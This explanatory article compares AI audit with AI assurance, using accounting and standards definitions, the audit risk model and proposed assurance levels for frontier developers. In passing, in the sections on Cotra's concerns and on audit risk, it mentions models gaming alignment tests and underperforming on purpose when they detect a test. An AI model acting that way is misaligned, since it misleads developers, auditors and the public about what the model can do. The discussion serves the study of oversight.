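# AI Audit and AI Assurance: How They Differ, and Whether Independent Third-Party Audits Are Feasible Today

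## What auditing and assurance mean outside AI

An audit is an examination of an organisation, a product or a set of records against stated criteria, ending in reported findings. Assurance is justified confidence that a claim is true, and the word is also used for the work that produces that confidence. Accountants apply both terms to company finances, and standards bodies speak of auditing products, services and management systems. Governments, researchers and companies have since borrowed the terms for outside checks on AI systems and the firms that build them, often treating them as synonyms. In accounting, an audit is one kind of assurance work, such as the audit of a company's yearly accounts.

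### The yearly accounts

Each year a company's managers prepare financial statements showing what the company owns and owes, what it earned, and how much cash came in and went out. The managers have reasons to make these figures look good, and shareholders deciding whether to keep their stake and banks deciding whether to lend cannot check the books themselves. An outside accounting firm therefore examines the books, compares the statements with the applicable accounting rules, and gives a written opinion on whether the statements present the company's position fairly. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which writes international standards for this work, notes that national laws and people with a stake in the company often require this check so that readers can trust the figures (IAASB, 2021).

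In a financial audit, a company's managers make claims about its finances, an auditor checks them, and shareholders and lenders rely on the result. The auditor does not judge whether the company is a good business, so a firm that loses money all year can still receive a clean opinion if its accounts report the losses correctly.

### The elements of an assurance engagement

An audit of accounts is one type of assurance engagement. In an assurance engagement, a practitioner (the person or firm doing the checking) gathers evidence and states a conclusion to raise other people's confidence in some piece of information. This definition comes from the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for checks on matters other than past financial figures, and its accompanying framework. The standard is still current, and narrow amendments on the use of outside experts (IAASB, 2026)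 apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

The framework has five elements: three parties, a subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a written report.

An assurance engagement involves a practitioner, a responsible party (who answers for the thing under examination) and the intended users of the report. The responsible party may use the report but cannot be its only user. The other users may belong to the same company. For example, a supervisory board can ask for a check on what the executive board tells it. The practitioner decides which procedures to carry out, and may have to add more if something unexpected turns up. Accountants also sell "agreed-upon procedures", which the IAASB does not count as assurance. The client and accountant agree the steps beforehand, and the accountant reports the findings from each step without giving an overall conclusion.

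The subject matter can be almost anything that different people could measure consistently. Besides finances, the IAASB mentions the capacity of a facility, greenhouse gas emissions, the controls in an IT system and compliance with a law. An audit of yearly accounts is an "attestation engagement" because the company measures its own finances and the auditor checks the result. In a "direct engagement", the practitioner also does the measuring.

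Criteria are the benchmarks for that measurement, such as the financial reporting rules for accounts. The IAASB asks that criteria be relevant to users' decisions, complete enough to leave out nothing important, reliable when different practitioners use them, neutral, and understandable. The choice of criteria can change the result. In the IAASB's example, one company might measure customer satisfaction by the number of complaints it resolved and another by repeat purchases within three months, and they would get different results for the same customers. "Vague descriptions of expectations" do not qualify as criteria. Criteria that are unsuitable for a thorough engagement are also unsuitable for a lighter one, in which the practitioner promises less.

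Evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, and more evidence may not make up for poor quality. The IAASB generally ranks evidence from outside the company above evidence from inside it, what the practitioner observes above what the practitioner is told, and written records above later recollection. If the company withholds evidence the practitioner needs, a clean conclusion is no longer appropriate.

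The written report states the conclusion. Its wording depends on whether the practitioner has obtained reasonable assurance, the stronger grade, or only limited assurance.

### An audit is one kind of assurance

An audit of accounts has all five elements, so it is a type of assurance engagement rather than an alternative to one. The IAASB uses "Assurance Standards" as the collective name for its standards on audits, reviews (a lighter check of financial statements) and other assurance engagements. ISAE 3000 belongs to the last group, and its full title refers to assurance engagements "other than audits or reviews of historical financial information".

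An accountant who checked an AI developer's safety claims under ISAE 3000 would be carrying out an assurance engagement but, strictly speaking, not an audit, because the claims are not financial. The IAASB also expects practitioners whose work falls outside the definition of an assurance engagement, such as consultants who advise a client for the client's own benefit, to avoid using "assurance", "audit" or "review" inappropriately in their reports, since readers might trust the report more than the work justifies.

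Outside accounting, "audit" has a wider meaning. *Conformity assessment* (2020) is the reference vocabulary for product and management standards, published by ISO and IEC, the two bodies that run the worldwide system of technical standards. It defines an audit as a process of gathering relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it meets requirements set in advance. Products, services, processes and management systems can all be audited, and a company can audit itself. An examination of an AI system easily fits this definition.

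### Who does the checking

Because a company can audit itself, it matters who performs the audit. NIST, the US government's standards agency, describes the first party as generally the supplier or manufacturer, the second party as generally the purchaser or user, and the third party as an independent entity. A toy maker that tests its own paint for lead is a first party. A shop chain that sends staff to inspect the toy maker's factory before placing an order is a second party, and a laboratory with no interest in selling or buying the toys is a third party.

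These labels are separate from the three roles in an assurance engagement. For example, when a third party assesses toys, the assessor is the practitioner, the toy maker is the responsible party, and parents might be the intended users.

Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a consultant who carries out an internal audit on a company's behalf and under its control is doing first-party work, so hiring someone from outside does not by itself produce a third-party check. Regulators who protect consumers are second parties, because they represent the interests of users. On that reading, a government institute that tests AI models could also be a second party. It is a third party under a simpler test, which requires only that the assessor be neither the developer nor its customer.

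Many organisations have a permanent internal audit function. The IAASB defines it as a function that performs assurance and consulting work to evaluate and improve the organisation's governance, risk management and internal controls. A bank's internal auditors might check whether loan officers follow the lending rules, then report their findings to the bank's board. An outside firm carries out an external audit, and the readers of its report include people outside the company, as with the audit of yearly accounts.

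Four other activities often travel under the name of audit:

| Activity | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A test or study that measures what something can do or how it behaves | A laboratory measures how much weight a climbing rope holds before it snaps |
| Inspection | An examination that determines whether something meets requirements, with professional judgement where the requirements are general | An engineer checks a lift against the safety code |
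| Certification | A third party's formal statement that something meets set requirements | A certification body gives a factory a certificate for its quality management |
| Accreditation | A third party's formal statement that a checking body is competent and impartial | A national accreditation body confirms that the certification body is fit to certify factories |

The usual word in AI is "evaluation"; the nearest ISO/IEC term is "testing". An evaluation can produce a number without a verdict. For example, a test can show how many kilograms a rope held, but deciding whether that is enough requires separate criteria. A table in StandardsPortal's *Conformity assessment approaches* shows that a manufacturer may test and inspect its own goods, but only a third party can certify or accredit. When a company states that its own product meets the requirements, ISO/IEC call the statement a declaration.

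### Carrying the terms over to AI

Some of this transfers easily to AI. The responsible party is the company that develops or deploys an AI system. The practitioner is the outside assessor, and the intended users may be customers, regulators or the public.

The subject matter needs more care, because an "AI audit" can cover at least three different things. The first is a model, the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. The second is a product built around a model. NTIA's *Glossary of Terms* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, makes this distinction by defining a model as a component of an AI system. For example, a hospital's tool for deciding which patients to see first might contain another company's model, along with the hospital's instructions to it, a link to patient records and a screen for the nurse. The third is an organisation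 and its practices, such as whether a developer tests its models before release, records incidents, or gives anybody the authority to stop a launch.

Findings about one of these objects are weak evidence about the others. A model that does well in tests may fail in the hospital because the patient records are out of date. A developer with exemplary procedures can still release a model with a serious flaw. This matters because the best-known AI standard concerns organisations. In *What boards should demand from AI*, an opinion article for company directors, the data scientist Legara describes ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, as the first standard for AI management systems. Legara describes a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 of July 2025, as setting out the competence required of the bodies that certify against it. Certification shows that a company manages its AI work in the prescribed way.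 Legara treats whether a particular model performs within approved limits and without unintended bias as a question for an audit of that model.

Both arrangements for measurement also apply to AI. A developer can publish its own test results and have an outsider check them, as with yearly accounts, or the outsider can run the tests directly. The second arrangement is much more demanding for the outsider, who must know how to measure the model as well as how to audit.

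AI auditing differs from financial auditing in the criteria available to auditors. Financial auditors have detailed reporting rules to work from. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (*Scientific American*, September 2026) reports that no standard yet exists for what a rigorous audit involves at the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. "The model is safe" would fail the IAASB's test for suitable criteria, because two competent auditors could disagree about whether a model met it, even with the same evidence.

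When criteria are unsuitable, the IAASB lets the practitioner narrow the engagement to an aspect of the subject for which suitable criteria exist. The report may then need to make clear that it does not cover the whole subject. Another option is to develop better criteria. For example, if a developer has published a policy that promises certain tests before every release, an auditor may not be able to establish that the model is safe, but can probably establish whether the developer ran the tests. The IAASB accepts a company's internal code of conduct as a possible source of criteria, so a safety policy could serve too. But the company wrote the policy and may have left out what readers of the report most want to know. The auditor would therefore have to judge whether the policy was complete and neutral enough to audit against, which is harder than checking whether the company followed it.

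Another difficulty is that yearly accounts describe a past year, while people who ask whether an AI system is safe mostly want to know what it will do next. The IAASB expects less objective evidence to be available about the future than about the past. A conclusion about a process ordinarily covers only the period examined and gives no assurance that the process will keep working. The same limit applies in extreme form when a developer replaces an AI product's underlying model a month after the audit.

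### Why the question became pressing in 2026

These were specialist concerns until the autumn of 2026, when the leading AI companies began to promise outside checks under public pressure. A run of cybersecurity incidents involving AI, including a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, had caused alarm. Krywko reports that on 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down and proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies to verify that it had. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the agreement that six companies signed later that month, which included independent audits but no means of enforcement. By early December the six had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors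 to ‘monitor model safety’*, though the pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that the agreement does not specify who is qualified to assess the companies or what independence requires. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap matters to anyone who relies on the reports, because two companies could keep the same promise with checks of very different rigour.

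## How AI audit and AI assurance are defined, and where the definitions conflict

The six companies that promised outside checks in September 2026 had no agreed terms for those checks. Lukasz Szpruch, a programme director at the Alan Turing Institute, told an accountants' conference in 2025 that AI assurance has no fixed definition, according to *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025), an article from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW). "AI audit" has no fixed definition either. Governments and researchers have distinguished the two terms in at least four ways, so the same work can be an audit under one definition but not under another.

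### Audit as one method within assurance

Some people in AI follow accountants in treating an audit as one type of assurance. One is Emre Kazim, co-founder of the AI governance company Holistic AI. ICAEW reports that he and his colleagues at University College London set out to audit algorithms as seriously as accountants audit finances. They worked through explainability, robustness, privacy and bias, and came to use assurance as an "umbrella term". His company now divides the work into technical assessment, a review of controls and documentation, and a decision by the client about how much risk to accept. An auditor could examine the tests or the documentation, but could at most check that somebody with the authority to make the risk decision had made it.

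The best reason for this usage is that no single method is enough to justify trusting an AI system. Good test scores, for example, do not show whether anybody in the company reads the incident reports, and a company can keep tidy reports on a model that does not work. A word for the whole set of methods lets a buyer ask which of them the seller has used.

The drawback is that "assurance" is a vague term. Mark Cankett, a Deloitte partner who works on AI assurance, called it "a flexible tool that can address a variety of concerns". That flexibility suits a firm that sells assurance, but someone reading its report can learn very little from the word about what the firm did. The British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body, mostly avoids the word. Tim McGarr of BSI told the same conference that his organisation usually uses the term "conformity assessment", meaning testing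 for products and certification for organisations.

### Audit as the work, assurance as the confidence it produces

NTIA's 2024 glossary defines an AI audit as an activity, "an evaluation of performance and/or process against transparent criteria", applied to an AI system or model. It defines AI assurance as a result, "the product of a set of informational and evaluative practices" that can give people "justified confidence" that a system is trustworthy in the setting where it is used and does what its makers claim. The phrase "justified confidence" comes from international software standards, by way of the US research organisation MITRE.

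An auditor in this sense may only check the claims a company makes about its system, or may also judge how trustworthy the system is regardless of those claims. NTIA accepts that companies can audit themselves, but uses "audit" without a qualifier only for independent evaluations. It also calls an audit "an assurance tool", which is compatible with using "assurance" as an umbrella term. But Kazim uses "assurance" for a set of methods, while NTIA uses it for the result.

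The argument for NTIA's split is that an audit can leave people less confident than before. Suppose an auditor thoroughly examines a hospital's tool for deciding which patients to see first and finds that it ranks one in five emergency patients too low. Everyone who reads the audit now trusts the tool less. Someone who treats "audit" and "assurance" as synonyms would have to say that the hospital had obtained assurance. The split also allows for degrees of assurance, since two audits of the same system can justify very different amounts of confidence.

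Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) build on the same idea in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They describe an audit in general as a "systematic, evidence-based process" in which a qualified party examines an organisation's "activities, records, technologies, and claims". The purpose is to provide assurance that the organisation's information is accurate, that it meets applicable standards, or both. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels to grade how much assurance an audit provides.

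Their definition of frontier AI auditing is narrower. It combines "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims" with an evaluation of the developers' systems and practices "against relevant standards". The auditor must do both with "deep, secure access to non-public information". Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. "Assessment" covers either or both.

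Under the access requirement, even a skilled outsider who spent a month testing a public chatbot would not have conducted a frontier AI audit. Brundage and colleagues defend the requirement because public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. But they are also advocating for the kind of institution they define, and their definition excludes most of the outside assessments that existed when they wrote, which by their own account relied on public information and public products.

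### Audit as a verdict afterwards, assurance as continuing improvement

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) treats an audit as an examination of an AI system's outcomes, mainly after deployment, to find failures and breaches of rules. In the paper's account, assurance also covers the process behind those outcomes, continues throughout the system's life, and involves working with the people around the system to reduce its risks. The paper gives assurance a "proactive, improvement-oriented, and potentially voluntary posture", and associates "audit" with work that is "retrospective, punitive, and compliance-triggered".

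Kim and colleagues' strongest reason is that audits are meant to hold organisations to account but rarely do. They cite Birhane and colleagues, who attribute this partly to auditors focusing too much on the model's outputs. For example, an auditor who sees only the scores from a tool that allocates housing might never learn that caseworkers ignore them. An assessor who arrives earlier can also find problems while they are easy to fix, and a company may let someone in more readily if it expects advice instead of a verdict.

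The researchers say they borrow the definition from business accounting. By their account, an audit in that field checks a company's statements, while assurance examines the processes that produce its records. This does not match the IAASB's standards, which let a practitioner give assurance on something as limited as a greenhouse gas emissions figure.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for the broad, continuing examination they call assurance. Raji and colleagues describe audits that continue throughout a system's life. Mökander distinguishes "process audits" of a company's governance from "technology-oriented audits" of its systems, and argues that an effective audit links the two. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation and monitor it continuously, so their audit has most of the features that Kim and colleagues reserve for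 assurance. Kim and colleagues also grant that an audit is "one (albeit major) element of assurance", a view that fits the accountants' usage better than a contrast between punishing and helping does.

They also use "third-party" loosely, requiring only that the assessors come from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. A separate department of the same company would qualify, though ISO/IEC would call it a first party.

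### Checking against a standard, or asking what could go wrong

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body, distinguishes two kinds of assurance in *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021). In compliance assurance, an assessor compares a system with "an existing set of standards". In risk assurance, the assessor asks "an open-ended question about how a system works" to identify and measure harms that may not have been listed in advance.

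The compliance family contains certification, accreditation, the business audit and formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system meets a requirement. The risk family contains impact assessments, bias audits and red teaming, in which testers act as adversaries. The CDEI therefore puts audits in both families, and it complains in the same article that people use "audit" loosely for both.

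The distinction is useful because the two kinds of work need different people. When a standard already specifies what to look for, an outside assessor can apply it in the same way to many companies, and the CDEI considers independence essential. Without a standard, the assessor has to judge which risks matter and how much evidence is enough. That takes detailed knowledge of the setting, which the organisation using the system often has, so the CDEI regards outside expertise as helpful but independence as optional.

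Organisations that confuse AI audit with AI assurance choose the wrong tool. The CDEI saw people demand impact assessments for common problems that a standard could handle, which led to "complex and burdensome efforts". It also saw people talk as if audits could achieve larger goals that need open-ended work.

The CDEI's relaxed view of independence is the weakest part of its scheme. A company that assesses itself can more easily overlook a risk when it chooses which risks count than when it works through someone else's list. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside frontier developers to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a product's release date. Independence may therefore matter more for assessing open questions about frontier models than for completing a checklist.

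The distinction is also not sharp. Standards can help with open-ended work by giving assessors a common language. The CDEI says the EU's data protection law has done this for privacy risks, even though it does not supply clear tests to pass. For bias, the CDEI doubts that everyone will ever accept a single concept of fairness. It suggests that there might be several accepted measures, and the people concerned would choose one to suit the case.

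### People who object to the word, and people who avoid it

ForHumanity, a nonprofit that drafts audit criteria for AI, holds that finance settled the meanings of "audit" and "assurance" long ago. In its *Taxonomy*, "an audit with a small 'a'" is any deep look at an algorithm's fairness, accountability and transparency, while capitalized Audit and Assurance refer to the principles of financial auditing. ForHumanity argues that the AI ethics industry has created "harmful confusion for the public and for the owners of algorithms" by mixing up the two senses.

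It is fair to complain that people use "audit" loosely, but returning to the strict financial definition would not solve the problem. The IAASB's definition would exclude every examination of an AI system, and people who certify products and management systems use the word in a much wider sense that is just as well established.

Frontier developers have often preferred the blander word "assessment". Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes outside checks on frontier models in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) and expressly excludes "broader AI auditing practices" and "regulatory compliance assessments". Under the Forum's scheme, an outsider can confirm the developer's own tests, probe the model with different methods, or supply expertise and extra capacity that the developer lacks. To confirm a developer's work, an outsider might repeat a test in which the model narrowly missed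 a danger threshold, or check whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion. Although the Forum excludes broader auditing, NTIA would call this confirmation work an audit if the outsider were independent.

There is good reason to be cautious about the word "audit", which might suggest a shared standard that does not exist. According to the Frontier Model Forum, tests of frontier capabilities lack technical standards, and assessors design their studies so differently that readers can hardly compare the results. "Assessment" also commits a company to less, since it implies neither fixed criteria nor a published verdict. GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, uses the term in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, but still asks for independent evaluators who have access like an employee's, work continuously, and publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

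METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, does not claim to be an auditor. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it "has not intended to claim to have audited anything", or to claim that it provides "meaningful oversight or accountability". It offers instead to help governments or other auditors run tests that it designs. METR describes its purpose as informing the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, which it can do without vouching for anyone's safety. It has also published a proposal for "better informing the public about loss-of-control risks", meaning the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

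In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who studies risks from advanced AI and was writing in a personal capacity, considers verifying and auditing valuable roles for outsiders. But she worries that talk of them is "putting the cart before the horse", because companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. There is also no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, which are meant to show whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the model to game those tests.

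Cotra wants the evidence made public first so that people can develop standards from it. Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden and unintended goals, is more willing to begin before then. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes evaluations inside companies based on "verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims", and draws many of its principles from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. This approach might force companies to state their claims precisely enough to check, although a company that chooses its own claims can choose ones it expects to pass.

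### Four cases

Some capability tests are run before a model's release, such as those METR summarised for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. If an outsider measures how well an unreleased model finds security holes in software, but has no threshold or claim to compare the score with, the test is only an evaluation. If the developer has claimed that the model falls below a danger threshold, and the outsider repeats the tests behind that claim, the work fits NTIA's definition of an audit. Brundage and colleagues would call this verification, but they consider isolated tests of a model insufficient for judging the safety of a company's practices as a whole.

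In a bias audit of a hiring tool, an assessor might submit pairs of equally good CVs, one with a white British-sounding name and one with a South Asian-sounding name, and compare the scores. The CDEI classifies bias audits as risk assurance, its category for open-ended methods in which the assessor must judge which risks to consider. But an employer may commission the audit to comply with a law, such as New York City's Local Law 144 on automated hiring tools. The more the law specifies what the assessor must measure, the closer the audit comes to compliance assurance.

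BSI already certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard, as McGarr told the ICAEW conference. Strictly, the certificate is a statement, and the audit is the examination that comes before it. NTIA's wording is inconsistent on whether that examination counts as an AI audit. It calls an audit "broader" than a conformity assessment, which can cover an organisation, but it defines an AI audit "with respect to an AI system or model", which excludes an examination of a company's management.

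On 5 November 2026, METR published two documents about AI research and development at Anthropic, using the approach to risk assessment it had published in October. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses the open question of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) checks Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risks from its July models were low. METR agreed with the claim but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The assessors and their access were largely the same for both documents, but only the review looks much like an audit.

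The table applies each definition to the four cases. Under the definitions from NTIA and Brundage and colleagues, assurance depends on how much confidence the findings justify, so "audit" in their rows can become "both" if the findings justify enough confidence.

| Definition | Capability test before release | Bias audit of a hiring tool | Management-system certificate | METR's October 2026 approach |
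|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAASB: an audit of accounts is one kind of assurance | Neither, if the tester only reports a score | Assurance, if the assessor states a conclusion | Assurance, if the certifier reports to outside readers | Assurance at most, and only where suitable criteria exist |
| NTIA: audit is the work, assurance the confidence | Neither for a bare score; audit if an outsider uses stated criteria | Audit, if independent | Probably neither | Audit for the review; neither for the open assessment |
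| Kim and colleagues: audit looks back, assurance continues and improves | Neither | Audit | Neither | Closer to assurance |
| CDEI: compliance assurance and risk assurance | Assurance (risk) | Both, as an "audit" within risk assurance | Assurance (compliance) | Assurance (risk for the open assessment, compliance for the review) |
| Brundage and colleagues: audit tests claims and standards | Neither on its own | Audit, but not a frontier AI audit | Audit of the organisation, but not a frontier AI audit | Audit for the review; neither for the open assessment |

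Several of these entries are judgement calls, and a lawyer or an accountant could dispute some of them. Even so, no column has the same answer in every row.

Some assessments combine features of both audit and assurance as Kim and colleagues define them. A test before release examines outcomes, as an audit does, but takes place earlier than an audit would. A certifier examines processes, as in assurance, but does so to check compliance, as in an audit. METR's staff looked inside the company while it was developing models, as in assurance, but then reported their judgement to the public instead of working out improvements with the company's staff. Timing and attitude are worth knowing about any assessment, but they do not divide assessments into two kinds. The distinction between process and outcome is still valid as a description of what the assessor examined.

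The CDEI's distinction between a standard and an open question works better. It explains why a bare score differs from a test against a threshold, and why the two documents METR published together differ. Readers can ask whether a system met a standard, but they depend much more on the assessor's judgement about where to look when the assessment starts from an open question.

NTIA's distinction also still holds, because any of the four cases could leave a reader more or less confident. But NTIA does not settle whose confidence counts. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from both of METR's documents, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative in the open assessment. METR's staff could therefore be justifiably confident of a conclusion that readers must take largely on trust. Brundage and colleagues treat the auditor's confidence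 and the confidence of sceptical outsiders as separate goals of an audit, which seems right.

### What goes wrong when a reader takes an audit for assurance

An auditor answers a bounded question, so it is a mistake to treat the answer as a reason for confidence in the whole system. An employer whose hiring tool passes a bias audit may conclude that the tool is good at picking staff, which the auditor never examined. A hospital may buy a diagnostic tool from a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and skip its own tests. Szpruch warned accountants against this shortcut at the ICAEW conference, saying that nobody can evaluate a system without knowing exactly what the buyer will use it for. He called the performance results in OpenAI's system cards, the documents that accompany its models, useful first steps but "very generic".

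The mistake gets worse with time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They propose that auditors attach conditions to their findings and that the findings lapse once the conditions no longer hold. For example, METR's agreement that risks were low applied to Anthropic's models as of 15 July. A reader in November who applied it to the company's newest model would have gone beyond what METR found. Companies have little incentive to correct such readings, since "independently audited" is better advertising than a description that includes the audit's date and the fact that the company chose the threshold.

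A narrow audit is useful even though it does not prove the whole system safe. It can confirm, for example, that a developer ran the tests it promised, which outsiders could not otherwise know. The CDEI suggests that the prospect of an outside audit may also push a company to improve its internal checks.

The choice of words also affects what companies promised in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the September agreement as a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". If that is the agreement's actual wording, a company could keep its promise by hiring an evaluator to measure a model and publish the score, without anyone comparing the company's conduct with a standard.

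## How much confidence an audit can give

An assessor may spend three weeks or three years comparing a company's conduct with a standard, and readers should not trust the two results equally. Accountants therefore grade their assurance and word each conclusion to match the grade. Brundage and colleagues have proposed a scale with more grades for frontier developers.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

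The IAASB recognises two grades of assurance. For reasonable assurance, which an audit of yearly accounts gives, the practitioner does enough work to reduce the risk of wrongly approving the information to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and accepts a higher risk. Only material errors count, meaning those large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the report.

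Suppose an AI developer publishes the number of safety incidents it had last year. For limited assurance, an accountant might ask staff how they record incidents and look for unusual jumps in the quarterly totals. For reasonable assurance, the accountant would probably also trace individual incidents back to the original logs and test whether the recording system records the incidents it should.

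Readers can tell the grades apart by the form of the conclusion. A practitioner with reasonable assurance states a positive opinion, such as "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law". A practitioner with limited assurance writes that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the company broke the law. Because that statement could be true even if the practitioner had hardly looked, the IAASB expects a limited assurance report to describe the work and its limits in more detail than a reasonable assurance report would. It also requires the work to raise readers' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential". This minimum is low, and limited assurance can reach just below reasonable assurance, so two limited assurance reports can deserve very different amounts of trust.

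Reasonable assurance is not certainty, because practitioners test samples and much of their evidence is persuasive but not conclusive. The IAASB says practitioners cannot ordinarily quantify the level of assurance they plan to obtain.

### The audit risk model

Accountants do have a formula for thinking about the problem. AccountingTools' *Audit risk model definition*, from a training site for accountants, gives it in its usual form:

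audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The definitions come from *AS 1101*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives the wrong opinion on accounts that contain a material error. Inherent risk is the chance that such an error arises, ignoring the company's own checks. Control risk is the chance that those checks fail to prevent or catch it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor then misses it. The auditor can only assess inherent and control risk, but can lower detection risk by doing more or better work.

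Suppose the auditor will tolerate an audit risk of 5%, and judges inherent risk to be 0.8 and control risk 0.5. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5) = 12.5%. In 100 such companies, a material error would arise in 80, and the companies' own checks would miss it in 40. The auditor would find 35 of those 40 errors and miss five. If the company's checks caught nothing, control risk would be 1 and detection risk could be at most 6.25%, so the auditor would have to test more.

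The 5% is easy to mistake for the share of clean opinions that are wrong, which is higher in this example. Assuming no false alarms, the auditor gives clean opinions to the 60 companies without a material error and to the five whose material errors it missed. Five of the 65 clean opinions, or about one in 13, are therefore wrong.

Auditors use the audit risk model for planning, not measurement. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, splits detection risk into two factors, one for tests of individual items and one for the auditor's other procedures. The PCAOB warns that the model is not a formula that includes everything relevant, and it describes the inputs as the auditor's subjective judgements.

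Sampling lets auditors reach firmer conclusions on some questions. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor checks 60 items, finds that the company followed its procedure every time, and may conclude that the true failure rate is probably no higher than 5%. If the rate were exactly 5%, the chance of finding no failures in 60 items would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 4.6%. An auditor could use the same method at an AI developer, for example by checking whether a manager had approved each of 60 randomly chosen instances of an employee gaining access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

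For a claim about what an AI model can do, nobody can yet give a well-founded estimate of inherent risk, control risk or detection risk. Consider the claim that a model does not give meaningful help with biological weapons:

- **Inherent risk** is the chance that the claim would be wrong if the developer had no checks of its own. An accountant can draw on a long history of companies whose errors later came to light. There are few frontier models, each differs from the last, and people may never learn whether a claim about a rare danger was true.
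- **Control risk** is the chance that the developer's own testing would miss the problem. To estimate it, someone would need a collection of models known to be dangerous and a count of how many the developer's tests flagged.
- **Detection risk** is the chance that the auditor's tests would miss it too. That depends on how good the auditor is at elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, and on whether the model behaves differently under test. An auditor who finds nothing has not learned how good the search was.

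Multiplying the figures is valid only if detection risk describes the errors that have already got past the company's checks, and those may be the hardest to find. If a model underperformed whenever it detected a test, for example, its results would probably mislead both the developer's testers and the auditor. An auditor who arrived at 12.5% from easier cases would be far too optimistic.

Nobody has settled how much audit risk to tolerate for AI either, though this is a choice rather than an estimate. A five per cent risk may be acceptable for an account balance but much too high for a claim about weapons that could kill thousands of people. This is consistent with the IAASB's guidance that the worse the consequences of a wrong conclusion, the more assurance readers generally need for it to be meaningful to them.

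### Four levels for frontier developers

Brundage and colleagues do not try to quantify these risks. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ mainly in how much the auditor examines and how much the auditor accepts from the company without checking. A high level means the auditor can be very confident in its findings, even if it finds that the company's safeguards are poor.

A claim about biological weapons shows how the levels differ, although the paper does not use this example. "Meaningful help" first needs a definition precise enough to audit against. A developer might define it as people without biology training doing more than 10% better on a set of planning and laboratory tasks with the model than similar people do with a search engine.

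At AAL-1, or limited assurance, the auditor examines one system, querying it through the company's API. The auditor can test several saved versions with the safety filters on or off, and receives a modest amount of internal information, such as an overview of the safeguards and signed statements about training. The auditor largely trusts what the company says. This audit can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. It would miss abilities that take sophisticated elicitation to bring out, and anything the company concealed.

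To check the weapons claim, an AAL-1 auditor might ask the model a private set of laboratory questions with its filters off. The auditor could then report finding no evidence of meaningful help in three weeks of testing, which is close to the accountant's "nothing has come to our attention". The auditor would have to trust the company's word that it meant to release the version tested.

AAL-2, or moderate assurance, covers one or more systems and the company's wider practices. Auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They see some of the model's internal workings, samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company used its computing power, and the company's safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough). They interview staff in several departments, repeat a sample of the company's tests, and look for signs that the model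 is underperforming on purpose. They also check that the model they tested is the one customers are using. These checks can expose carelessness and selective reporting of good results, but the auditors still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving them.

An AAL-2 auditor could repeat part of the developer's trial with novices, search the logs for trials with worse results, and read the records of the decision to release the model. The auditor might conclude that they had reproduced the result, that it fell below the threshold, and that the company had followed its release procedure. That conclusion could still mislead readers if the company had hidden a worse trial or was running an undisclosed model without safeguards.

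At AAL-3, or high assurance, everything the company does is in scope unless there is a reason to leave it out. Several accredited auditors have full access to the models, can examine any decision, and monitor the company continuously. Someone other than the company has to pay them. They no longer depend on the company's general honesty, but they assume that their monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. A company that tampered with the monitoring equipment could still deceive them.

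The weapons conclusion could now cover every major model the company had trained, and it would lapse if the company made a material change to any of them. If the company trained a model further on virology papers a month after the trial, the auditors should notice. Even so, Brundage and colleagues think that someone who expected the company to cheat at every opportunity would not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high.

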